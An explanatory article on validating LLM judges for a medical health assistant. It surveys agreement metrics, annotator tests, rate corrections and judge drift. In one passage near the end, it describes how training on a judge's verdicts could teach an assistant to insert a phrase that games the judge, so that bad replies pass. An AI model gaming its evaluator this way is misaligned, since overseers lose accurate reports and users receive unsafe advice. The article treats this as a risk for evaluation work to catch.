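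The researchers compared ways of choosing a judge on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges chosen by the standard forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse in later use than judges chosen using response sets. One reason is that models differ in how they handle a forced choice. On SummEval's fluency ratings, the chance that a judge would also have accepted "fluent" after choosing "not fluent" ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53. The main weakness of the experiment is that the human datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate the human response sets under a range of assumptions, and the 31% figure is a worst case.

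Their first recommendation, which takes little effort, is that the developer tell raters how to resolve doubtful cases or add a clearly defined "maybe". If that isn't possible, raters can mark every verdict they would accept. If a large set of forced-choice labels already exists, it may be enough to collect both a forced choice and all acceptable verdicts for a small part of it. In the experiments, 100 such items brought most of the benefit.

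Without such instructions, the interpretation of an ambiguous rule may depend on which model is the judge. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models on Korean support dialogues. In 36 cases, a client mentioned the grounds for an exception only indirectly, so the literal and intended readings of the rule led to different verdicts. Depending on the model, 43% to 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading. Five of the six models were highly consistent when given the same request repeatedly, so chance explains little of the difference.

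The right standard also depends on what the judge is for. If one clinician is responsible for what the assistant tells the public, the judge should match that clinician's judgements, even where colleagues would disagree. If the developer wants to estimate how clinicians in general would assess the replies, the judge should reproduce their disagreements, since these are part of what is being estimated.

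### Agreement between judges

Agreement among several LLM judges may not mean that they are right. Han and Kim's rewritten rubrics, for example, increased judges' agreement with each other but not with experts. Developers may still be tempted to rely on agreement between judges because clinicians' time is expensive.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared three kinds of agreement on the same texts. They used 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored every answer. The figures are average correlations between pairs of raters:

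| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |

On task quality, meaning whether the answer meets requirements that a reader can verify, a judge agreed with a person almost as well as another person did. On the other two criteria, which the researchers class as subjective, judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but judges agreed with people much less. A developer who saw only the agreement between judges could not detect this gap. Averaging more judges didn't close it, because the average moved towards what the judges had in common.

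The researchers attribute the difference to whether a criterion has a checkable answer. This is plausible, but three criteria are too few to establish it. Calling hallucinations subjective is also odd, since with enough effort people can often check whether an answer contains made-up facts.

The comparison has to use the same kind of target for judges and people. Many studies compare a judge with the average of several raters, which is easier to match because their individual quirks partly cancel out. For task quality, the judge's correlation with the average of all three people would be

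0.418 / √((1 + 2 × 0.474) / 3) ≈ 0.519

This assumes that the three people's scores vary equally, and it agrees with what Mukherjee and colleagues measured. A fair comparison measures one judge and one person against the same target, as some statistical tests of a judge against several annotators do. The 0.519 and the 0.474 between two people have different targets, so comparing them doesn't show that the judges did better than people.

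*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, found an even clearer gap in exact scores. Its three LLM judges agreed with each other far more than its three human annotators did. But the judges and annotators all ranked the three versions of the tested system in the same order.

How much judges agree also depends on the criterion. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges answer yes-or-no questions about replies by GPT-4o mini. One group of 56 requests concerned violence, crime and similar topics. The other 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The table shows average raw agreement between the judges on the English replies, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets:

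| Question about the reply | Violence and crime | Advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 95% (0.90) | 99.8% (0.40) |
| Is it helpful? | 90% (0.78) | 90% (0.19) |
| Is it safe? | 92% (0.60) | 74% (−0.04) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77% (0.52) | 77% (0.54) |
| Does it give warnings? | 81% (0.52) | 82% (0.13) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 54% (0.03) | 85% (0.19) |

Refusals are easy to recognise, and the judges identified them consistently in the first group. In the second group almost no reply was a refusal, so alpha depends on a handful of cases and is not very informative. The safety result is more worrying because the judges agreed on about three-quarters of the advice replies, which is no better than chance given how often they answered "yes".

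Much of this disagreement was about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in a regulated field, while the other judges usually rated it safe. Both positions are defensible, and the question "Is the response safe?" doesn't specify which one to apply. A majority vote would have adopted the more permissive policy without anyone deciding on it. Because the study has no human labels, it can't show whether the judges were right, even on refusals, where they agreed closely.

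Agreement between judges can still save experts some work. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, use it to narrow the candidate judges for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They found, for example, that one judge reported hallucinations that no other judge found. They say that this screening does not validate the remaining judges. Experts still have to grade the coach's replies independently, which hasn't yet happened in this project.

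### The same verdict for different reasons

Even when a judge and a clinician give the same verdict, they may have noticed different things. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied whether judges can tell when a medical reply leaves out something important. The health assistant's criterion is similar, since failing to express doubt is also an omission. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was better at recognising what a reply contained than what it lacked.

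The three judges were Llama 3.3 70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM and GPT-5 Mini. The researchers measured the chance that a judge would score a randomly chosen complete reply above a randomly chosen incomplete one. It was between 0.49 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. Adding graded examples and more instructions to one of Llama's prompts raised its F1 for incomplete replies from 0.42 to 0.75, but this chance barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.64. F1 rose because the judge labelled more replies incomplete, and most replies in that dataset were incomplete.

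In 8,725 comparisons, the judge and the clinician both called a reply incomplete. Their reasons matched as follows:

| Reasons for calling the reply incomplete | Share |
|---|---|
| The same main omission | 24.6% |
| Partly overlapping omissions | 45.2% |
| Entirely different omissions | 30.2% |

One reply concerned lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician objected that it didn't warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge's output criticised it for not explaining when to stop exercising and which conditions, such as preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), make weightlifting unsafe. Because their verdicts matched, an ordinary comparison would count this as a success for the judge.

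These percentages are less reliable than they look. GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the judges, compared the reasons using a few examples that the researchers had labelled. For the HealthBench part of the data, GPT-4.1 produced the "clinician" verdicts by applying criteria that physicians wrote. The researchers also measured only whether a judge found what the clinician had found, but a reply can lack two important things, so a judge that names a different omission isn't necessarily wrong.

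A developer who uses the judge only to count bad replies might accept a correct verdict given for the wrong reason, although such verdicts are less likely to stay correct when the assistant changes. The reason matters immediately if a program uses the judge's explanation to rewrite replies. In the pregnancy example, the program would add a paragraph about preeclampsia and still not mention the falling weights.

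## What to check before relying on a customised judge

The health assistant's developer now has a written criterion, a judge prompt and perhaps some graded examples. The table lists seven checks to make before using the judge's verdicts. Their order matters because later checks depend on earlier ones. For example, error rates mean little if the clinician graded the replies before settling what the criterion meant.

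| Check | Failure it can detect |
|---|---|
| Grade a varied set of replies, then fix the criterion | The written criterion differs from what the clinician wants |
| Have several people label a fresh sample | People read the criterion differently, or the prompt works only on the replies used to tune it |
| Measure chance-corrected agreement and both error rates | The judge looks accurate only because one verdict is very common |
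| Repeat the prompt, then reword it | Verdicts depend on chance or phrasing |
| Edit replies in the named property and in irrelevant ones | The judge grades some other property |
| Test on the population, language and model to be judged | Error rates are worse in use than in the test |
| Check again after any change of judge, prompt or assistant | Old error rates no longer apply |

### Settling the criterion and collecting labels

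Criteria drift is the reason to start with a round of grading. *LLJ Cards*, by Chehbouni and colleagues, recommends a pilot that mixes random and difficult cases. It also suggests starting with what the system must not do, which people often find easier to describe than good behaviour. Two clinicians might disagree about the best way to express doubt but readily agree that "Ibuprofen is safe with your tablets" is unacceptable when nobody knows which tablets the person takes.

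The pilot can also reveal rules that don't need an LLM judge. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found that a judge's verdicts can be stable while its reasoning is not, and recommends using code for anything a program can verify. For example, a program can check whether a reply includes a required emergency number.

The developer then needs labels on replies that were not used to write the prompt or choose between versions of it. A prompt adjusted to fit 100 replies will usually do worse on the next 100. The new sample should also be random. If clinicians graded only the replies that the judge failed, their labels would show how many it had failed wrongly, but not how many bad replies it had passed. The clinicians should grade without seeing the judge's scores, as DeShong and colleagues propose for their dental hygiene coach.

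Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* says that one expert is enough to get started, but that the judge will inherit that person's biases. Two experts can reveal a disagreement but cannot break a tie. The guide also prefers 30 good labels from an expert to 300 from people without the expertise. Thirty labels are too few to measure how often the judge misses bad replies, though the advice may be sound for writing a prompt. If three of the 30 replies are bad and the judge catches all three, the 95% confidence interval for the share it catches still extends down to 29%.

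### Measuring errors and looking for their causes

On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points. But kappa doesn't show whether a judge mostly misses bad replies or mostly raises false alarms, so the developer also needs two separate rates:

sensitivity = bad replies that the judge fails / all bad replies

specificity = good replies that the judge passes / all good replies

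In the earlier example of 100 replies, the judge's specificity was 0.96, but its sensitivity was only 0.33. Lopsided error rates like these may be common. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, found that the 14 models it tested recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but were weak at spotting invalid feedback.

To test the prompt, the developer runs it twice unchanged, then runs a reworded version, and compares individual verdicts as well as pass rates. The agreement between the two identical runs is the baseline for judging the effect of the rewording, as in JudgeSense.

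A developer can test whether the judge responds to the criterion by editing the replies. Chen and colleagues' two measures, S for invariance and R for responsiveness, apply directly. For the uncertainty criterion, the developer could delete a stated doubt, replace it with "I am not a doctor", or move it three paragraphs away from the relevant claim. Each edit should turn a pass into a fail, and a clinician should confirm that the edited reply does fail the criterion.

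The irrelevant edits should include formatting changes. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judges and found that their bias towards a presentation style, usually formatted text over plain prose, measured between 0.10 and 0.76. Position bias was never above 0.04, so a developer who tested only by swapping the order of replies would have missed the larger style bias.

A judge that does well on one model's replies may do badly on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this with Youden's J:

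J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its J was 0.382 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.094 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. The judge and the subject were the same, but the verdicts on Gemma's answers were almost unrelated to the truth. The health assistant's developer therefore needs labelled replies from the model the public will use, covering each language the service offers and the kinds of question people send.

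These results hold only until something changes, such as the model behind the judge. MagicSchool, a company whose teaching tools have millions of users, runs LLM judges on its products' output. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pass rate from MagicSchool's factual-accuracy judge fell from 97% to 11% in a single day after a supplier upgraded the judge's model. The products hadn't become worse, but the team had to work to establish that.

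A fixed set of labelled replies makes such a shift easy to detect, because the developer can rerun the judge on it after every change to the judge's model or prompt. The set is less useful when the assistant changes, since old replies can't contain new kinds of failure, so clinicians then have to label some new replies.

### Whether the judge can stand in for a clinician

The developer still has to decide whether the measured agreement is high enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test for this that compares the judge with individual human graders. The test needs at least three graders and usually 50 to 100 items.

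Suppose clinicians A, B and C have graded the same 100 replies. The developer sets A's verdicts aside and checks, for each reply, whether the judge or A agrees better with B and C. If they do equally well, both get credit. Write ρ_judge for the share of replies on which the judge does at least as well as A, and ρ_A for the share on which A does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats A if a t-test supports

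ρ_judge > ρ_A − ε

Here ε is an allowance for the higher cost of human grading. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The developer repeats the comparison with B set aside, then with C set aside instead, and corrects for multiple tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the clinicians.

If the judge and A tie on 80 replies, the judge does better on 8, and A does better on 12, then ρ_judge is 0.88 and ρ_A is 0.92. With an allowance (ε) of 0.2, the judge easily passes the comparison with A, although A did slightly better. With an allowance of 0.1, the same results are not enough to pass. A pass therefore lets the developer say that the judge is not much worse than a typical clinician in the group, and ε determines how much worse it can be.

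On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompt. But the results depended heavily on the criterion. When the models graded emotional support for queer teenagers, they all passed on sensitivity and all failed on four of the other nine criteria. So the developer can't rely on a pass for another medical criterion and has to run the test on the uncertainty criterion.

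The basic test can even approve a useless judge when bad replies are rare. Suppose all three clinicians fail the same six replies out of 100, and the judge passes all 100. The judge ties with A on 94 replies and does worse on only 6, which is well within an allowance of 0.2. It therefore beats all three clinicians without assessing any of the replies. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which the health assistant's developer would need.

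Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose a successor that doesn't require the same people to grade every item. A program repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human verdicts on each. It replaces one of the three with the judge's verdict and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the program can be confident that

alpha with the judge > alpha of the people − 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the people)

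The allowance shrinks as people agree more. In the example with six bad replies, the clinicians' alpha is 1, so there is no allowance. Adding the judge that passes everything lowers alpha to about 0.48, so the judge fails.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets and found that about 100 items were often enough. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. When each model could use the best of up to five prompting methods, the number rose to 95. That second figure is probably a little high, because choosing the best of several attempts also selects lucky ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one method, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

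One set of images had independent correct labels, so the researchers could check whether the right models passed the test. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test still means little if the human graders barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass by following the majority of graders and ignoring a minority with its own consistent view. If pharmacists and doctors interpret the uncertainty criterion differently, the developer can run the test separately for each group.

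Han and colleagues use a different comparison in Judge's Verdict. They add the judge to a group of three people, calculate kappa for every pair, and work out a human-likeness score:

z = (judge's average kappa with the people − people's average kappa with each other) / standard deviation of the people's kappas

Han and colleagues call a judge human-like if z is between −1 and 1. Of the 27 judges that passed, 23 were in this range. The other four had a z above 1, so they agreed with the people more than the people agreed with each other. Han and colleagues call these four "super-consistent" and note that the higher agreement could reflect either greater reliability or an oversimplified reading of hard cases.

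One weakness of the score is that its standard deviation comes from only three numbers. Suppose the judge's average kappa with three clinicians is 0.60. If the clinicians' kappas with each other are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.68, z is about −1.2 and the judge fails. If they are 0.44, 0.64 and 0.84, their average is still 0.64, but z is about −0.2 and the judge passes, only because the clinicians' kappas vary more.

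In Han and colleagues' results, a difference of only about 0.02 in kappa changes z by 1. Their annotators, who had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot before the main work, were unusually consistent. If z is near zero, a developer can say that the judge agrees with these annotators about as well as they agree with each other, but z doesn't measure how many bad replies the judge misses. All the answers in the benchmark also came with a reference answer, which the health assistant's replies lack.

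### Correcting a reported rate

Suppose the judge fails 12% of this month's 10,000 replies. Some of those replies are fine, and some bad ones passed, so 12% is not the share that clinicians would fail. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

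If the sensitivity is 0.80 and the specificity is 0.95, the corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%.

If 93 of every 1,000 replies are bad, the judge correctly fails about 75 of them. It also wrongly fails about 45 of the 907 good ones, so it fails about 120 replies in total, or 12%. The formula converts that 12% back to the true rate of bad replies, 9.3%.

The raw rate is too high here because the 45 false alarms outnumber the 18 missed failures. At a true rate of 20%, the two kinds of error would cancel out, and above that the raw rate would be too low. The raw rate also understates changes in the true rate. If the true rate rose from 10% to 30%, the raw rate would rise only from 12.5% to 27.5%.

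The correction is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a limited number of human labels. Write p for the observed rate among n judged replies, t for the corrected rate, se for sensitivity and sp for specificity. If people have labelled m_bad bad replies and m_good good ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m_good + t² × se(1 − se)/m_bad] / (se + sp − 1)²

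Lee and colleagues' interval adds small adjustments for limited samples. For the health assistant, it gives these results:

| Labelled replies | Bad | Good | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 1.3% to 15.4% |
| 500 | 100 | 400 | 6.2% to 12.1% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 | 7.7% to 10.9% |

An interval based only on the 10,000 judged replies would run from 11.4% to 12.6%. It looks far more precise than any in the table, but it excludes the corrected rate of 9.3%.

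With 100 labels, about 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, because good replies are so common that a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the total a lot. Labelling more good replies would therefore help this developer more than labelling more bad ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

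Measuring each judge's errors can also work better than adding judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* used five labelled datasets to model the error rates of 14 models. The largest error in the resulting estimates was 1.2%, about half that of the best combination of all 14.

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human labels instead. People label a random sample, and the judge grades both that sample and everything else. In the version that Fiedler describes,

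estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose clinicians fail 10% of 500 randomly chosen replies, while the judge fails 13% of the same 500 and 12% of all 10,000. The judge's lower rate overall suggests that the sample contained slightly too many bad replies by chance. The method therefore adjusts the clinicians' rate by the difference between the judge's two rates, multiplied by a number λ chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. For a judge with these error rates, λ would be about 0.6, so the estimate is 10 + 0.6 × (12 − 13) = 9.4%.

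Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. With 500 randomly chosen replies, its margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the correction from sensitivity and specificity. With this judge, that correction is less precise than ignoring the judge and reporting the clinicians' own rate for the 500 replies, which has a margin of about 2.5 points.

Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity is more useful than prediction-powered inference when the labelled replies aren't a random sample of the replies the developer wants to measure. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that case, so it needs a new random sample of labelled replies each month. The correction still works if the share of bad replies changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so a developer could reuse last month's labels.

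Fiedler's results show how risky it is to assume that they stay the same. Suppose a new version of the assistant is no better, with a true failure rate of 9.3%, but expresses its unjustified claims more subtly. The judge's sensitivity falls to 0.60, and the judge now fails 10.1% of replies. If the developer corrects that figure using the old sensitivity, they get 6.8%, and the new version appears much better than the old one.

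The same error can reverse a comparison. In the biology test, a correction that used one set of error rates for both models gave a seemingly confident but wrong result, ranking the more accurate model below the less accurate one. Because the correction divides by J, a low J magnifies any mistake. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals, before trusting a corrected comparison.

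### When failures are rare

A judge with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms when the failure it looks for is rare. Suppose 0.1% of replies contain a dangerous failure, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. Among 100,000 replies, 100 are dangerous and the judge catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 replies. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags, about 9%, are correct.

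*Precision*, the share of flags that are right, had been even lower at MagicSchool. Rohlfs and colleagues describe 21 judges, each looking for one kind of failure, such as unearned praise or a mishandled safety crisis. The company had a second model re-examine 140,000 failures that its judges had reported over six months, and it rejected 94% of them.

The team began running most judges several times on each reply and raising an alarm only if every run failed the reply. It chose a model for each judge separately. It also softened many rubrics, for example by telling the judge to pass a reply if the violation was debatable or affected only a small part of the text. One rubric had failed any reply with three phrases of excessive praise close together, so it also failed warm but useful feedback. The new version did not fail a reply on the phrase count alone.

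On 2,482 artificial test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88. People and fixed rules confirmed 24 of the original flags as real failures, and people confirmed 43 of the later 88, so precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%.

This is a big improvement, but 30 of the 43 confirmed failures behind the 48.9% precision were replies that had been cut off or were structurally broken. Only 13 of the other 58 flags, or about 22%, were right. That figure is more relevant to a criterion like the health assistant's, which depends on what the reply means. The team also used the same test cases to choose the final settings, so precision on new cases could be lower. It could fall further in ordinary use if real failures are rarer there than in the test set.

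Making a judge less likely to flag problems could also make it miss serious failures. To check this, the team wrote and reviewed 570 extreme examples, 12 to 79 for each judge. The new versions caught all of them. But the examples were synthetic, and the team had dropped borderline ones, so the result doesn't show how many real failures the judges miss. Even for equally obvious failures, catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 73.5%.

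The health assistant's developer could copy the repeated runs but should be careful with the softer rubric. A single unjustified claim about a drug interaction can harm someone, even if the rest of the reply is fine. A rule that ignores failures affecting only a small part of the text would pass such a reply, which is the kind the clinician most wants to catch.

### Different uses need different evidence

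The developer can rank two versions of the assistant even if the judge's rates are wrong, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions. The difference between the raw rates is then J times the true difference. With a J of 0.75, a real improvement of 4 percentage points appears as 3.

A judge may not compare two versions fairly if one comes from its own model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own replies and those of related models higher than the replies' quality justified. Similarly, in search, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found that LLM judges significantly favoured rankings produced by other LLMs. A ranking also needs clear criteria and enough cases to separate the systems. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) warns that rankings from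 LLM-judged benchmarks can look reliable while being largely noise.

To estimate a failure rate, a developer needs to know the judge's error rates on the same kind of replies. Individual mistakes matter less, because the developer can use these rates to correct the total.

No such correction is possible when the judge decides what happens to a single reply. With a true failure rate of 9.3% and the error rates above, about 62% of the replies the judge blocks are actually bad, and so are about 2% of those it lets through. The developer has to decide whether that is acceptable. One option is to send a clinician the blocked replies and any reply whose verdict changes when the prompt is reworded. MagicSchool's rule that one passing run is enough suits a list of problems for staff to investigate later, but Rohlfs and colleagues say it would be wrong for a system that blocks messages as they are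 sent.

Training the assistant on the judge's verdicts is the most demanding use, because training changes which mistakes occur. Suppose the judge misses 18 of the 93 bad replies in every 1,000 because they contain "I can't tell" in an irrelevant place. Training rewards any reply that passes, so it might turn 38 of the 75 bad replies that the judge used to catch into good ones and teach the assistant to insert the phrase into the other 37.

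There are now 55 bad replies per 1,000, and the judge catches none of them. Its sensitivity has fallen from 0.80 to zero, although neither the judge nor its prompt has changed. It still wrongly fails about 47 good replies, which gives a reported failure rate of 4.7%. If the developer corrects that rate using the old error rates, the estimated failure rate is zero.

The assistant has improved a little, but the judge's figures greatly exaggerate the improvement. Labels from before training can't reveal this, so people have to grade replies from the trained model. In one project that Chehbouni and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on an LLM's feedback, then had people compare its replies with another model's and rate how harmless they were. During a long training run, the developer should collect new labels and edit some high-scoring replies to see whether the judge still responds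 to the criterion.

The same thing can happen without training. A developer who repeatedly rewrites the assistant's instructions and keeps whichever version the judge scores highest also selects for the judge's mistakes, but more slowly.

### Google's guidance and LLJ Cards

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google published a three-part method for auditing LLM judges in October 2026. Teams should run the judge repeatedly on the same output to see how much its scores vary. They should compare its verdicts with experts' using chance-corrected measures of agreement. They should also use several judges, either giving each one a single criterion or having at least two different models grade the same output.

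The first two parts match the evidence well. Giving each criterion its own judge also has some support, since separate requests often bring verdicts closer to people's. The advice about using different models needs more care. Google suggests that agreement between models can help teams spot a decline in evaluation quality without immediate human review. Sudden disagreement is a useful warning that something has changed. But judges often make the same mistakes, so their continued agreement is only weak evidence that quality hasn't declined. In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

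Google's three parts, as Lagonsin describes them, do not include editing replies to test whether the judge responds to the changes, correcting a reported rate, or repeating the human comparison for each model the judge will grade. A team could complete all three parts and still have a judge that fails to detect when an expression of doubt has been deleted from a reply.

*LLJ Cards* is broader, with 45 questions on five cards. Several concern decisions that statistics can't settle, such as whose values the criteria reflect and whether the property should be measured at all. Others cover which prompts the developer tried, when they decided to stop refining them, and how the judge will be maintained or retired. The cards include questions about whether the developer has tested validity and reliability, but they don't specify which tests to use. A developer could answer every question honestly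 without having seriously tested the judge, although readers would at least learn this from the answers.

Neither document sets a general pass mark, and Chehbouni and colleagues say that what counts as good enough depends on the task. They do ask what harm could follow from a wrong result, and the developer can start there. If the health assistant's judge wrongly fails a good reply, a clinician loses a few minutes reviewing it, but if the judge wrongly passes a bad one, someone may take ibuprofen with a drug that makes it dangerous. The developer should therefore set a minimum sensitivity before seeing any results, then find out how many false alarms the clinicians can handle.
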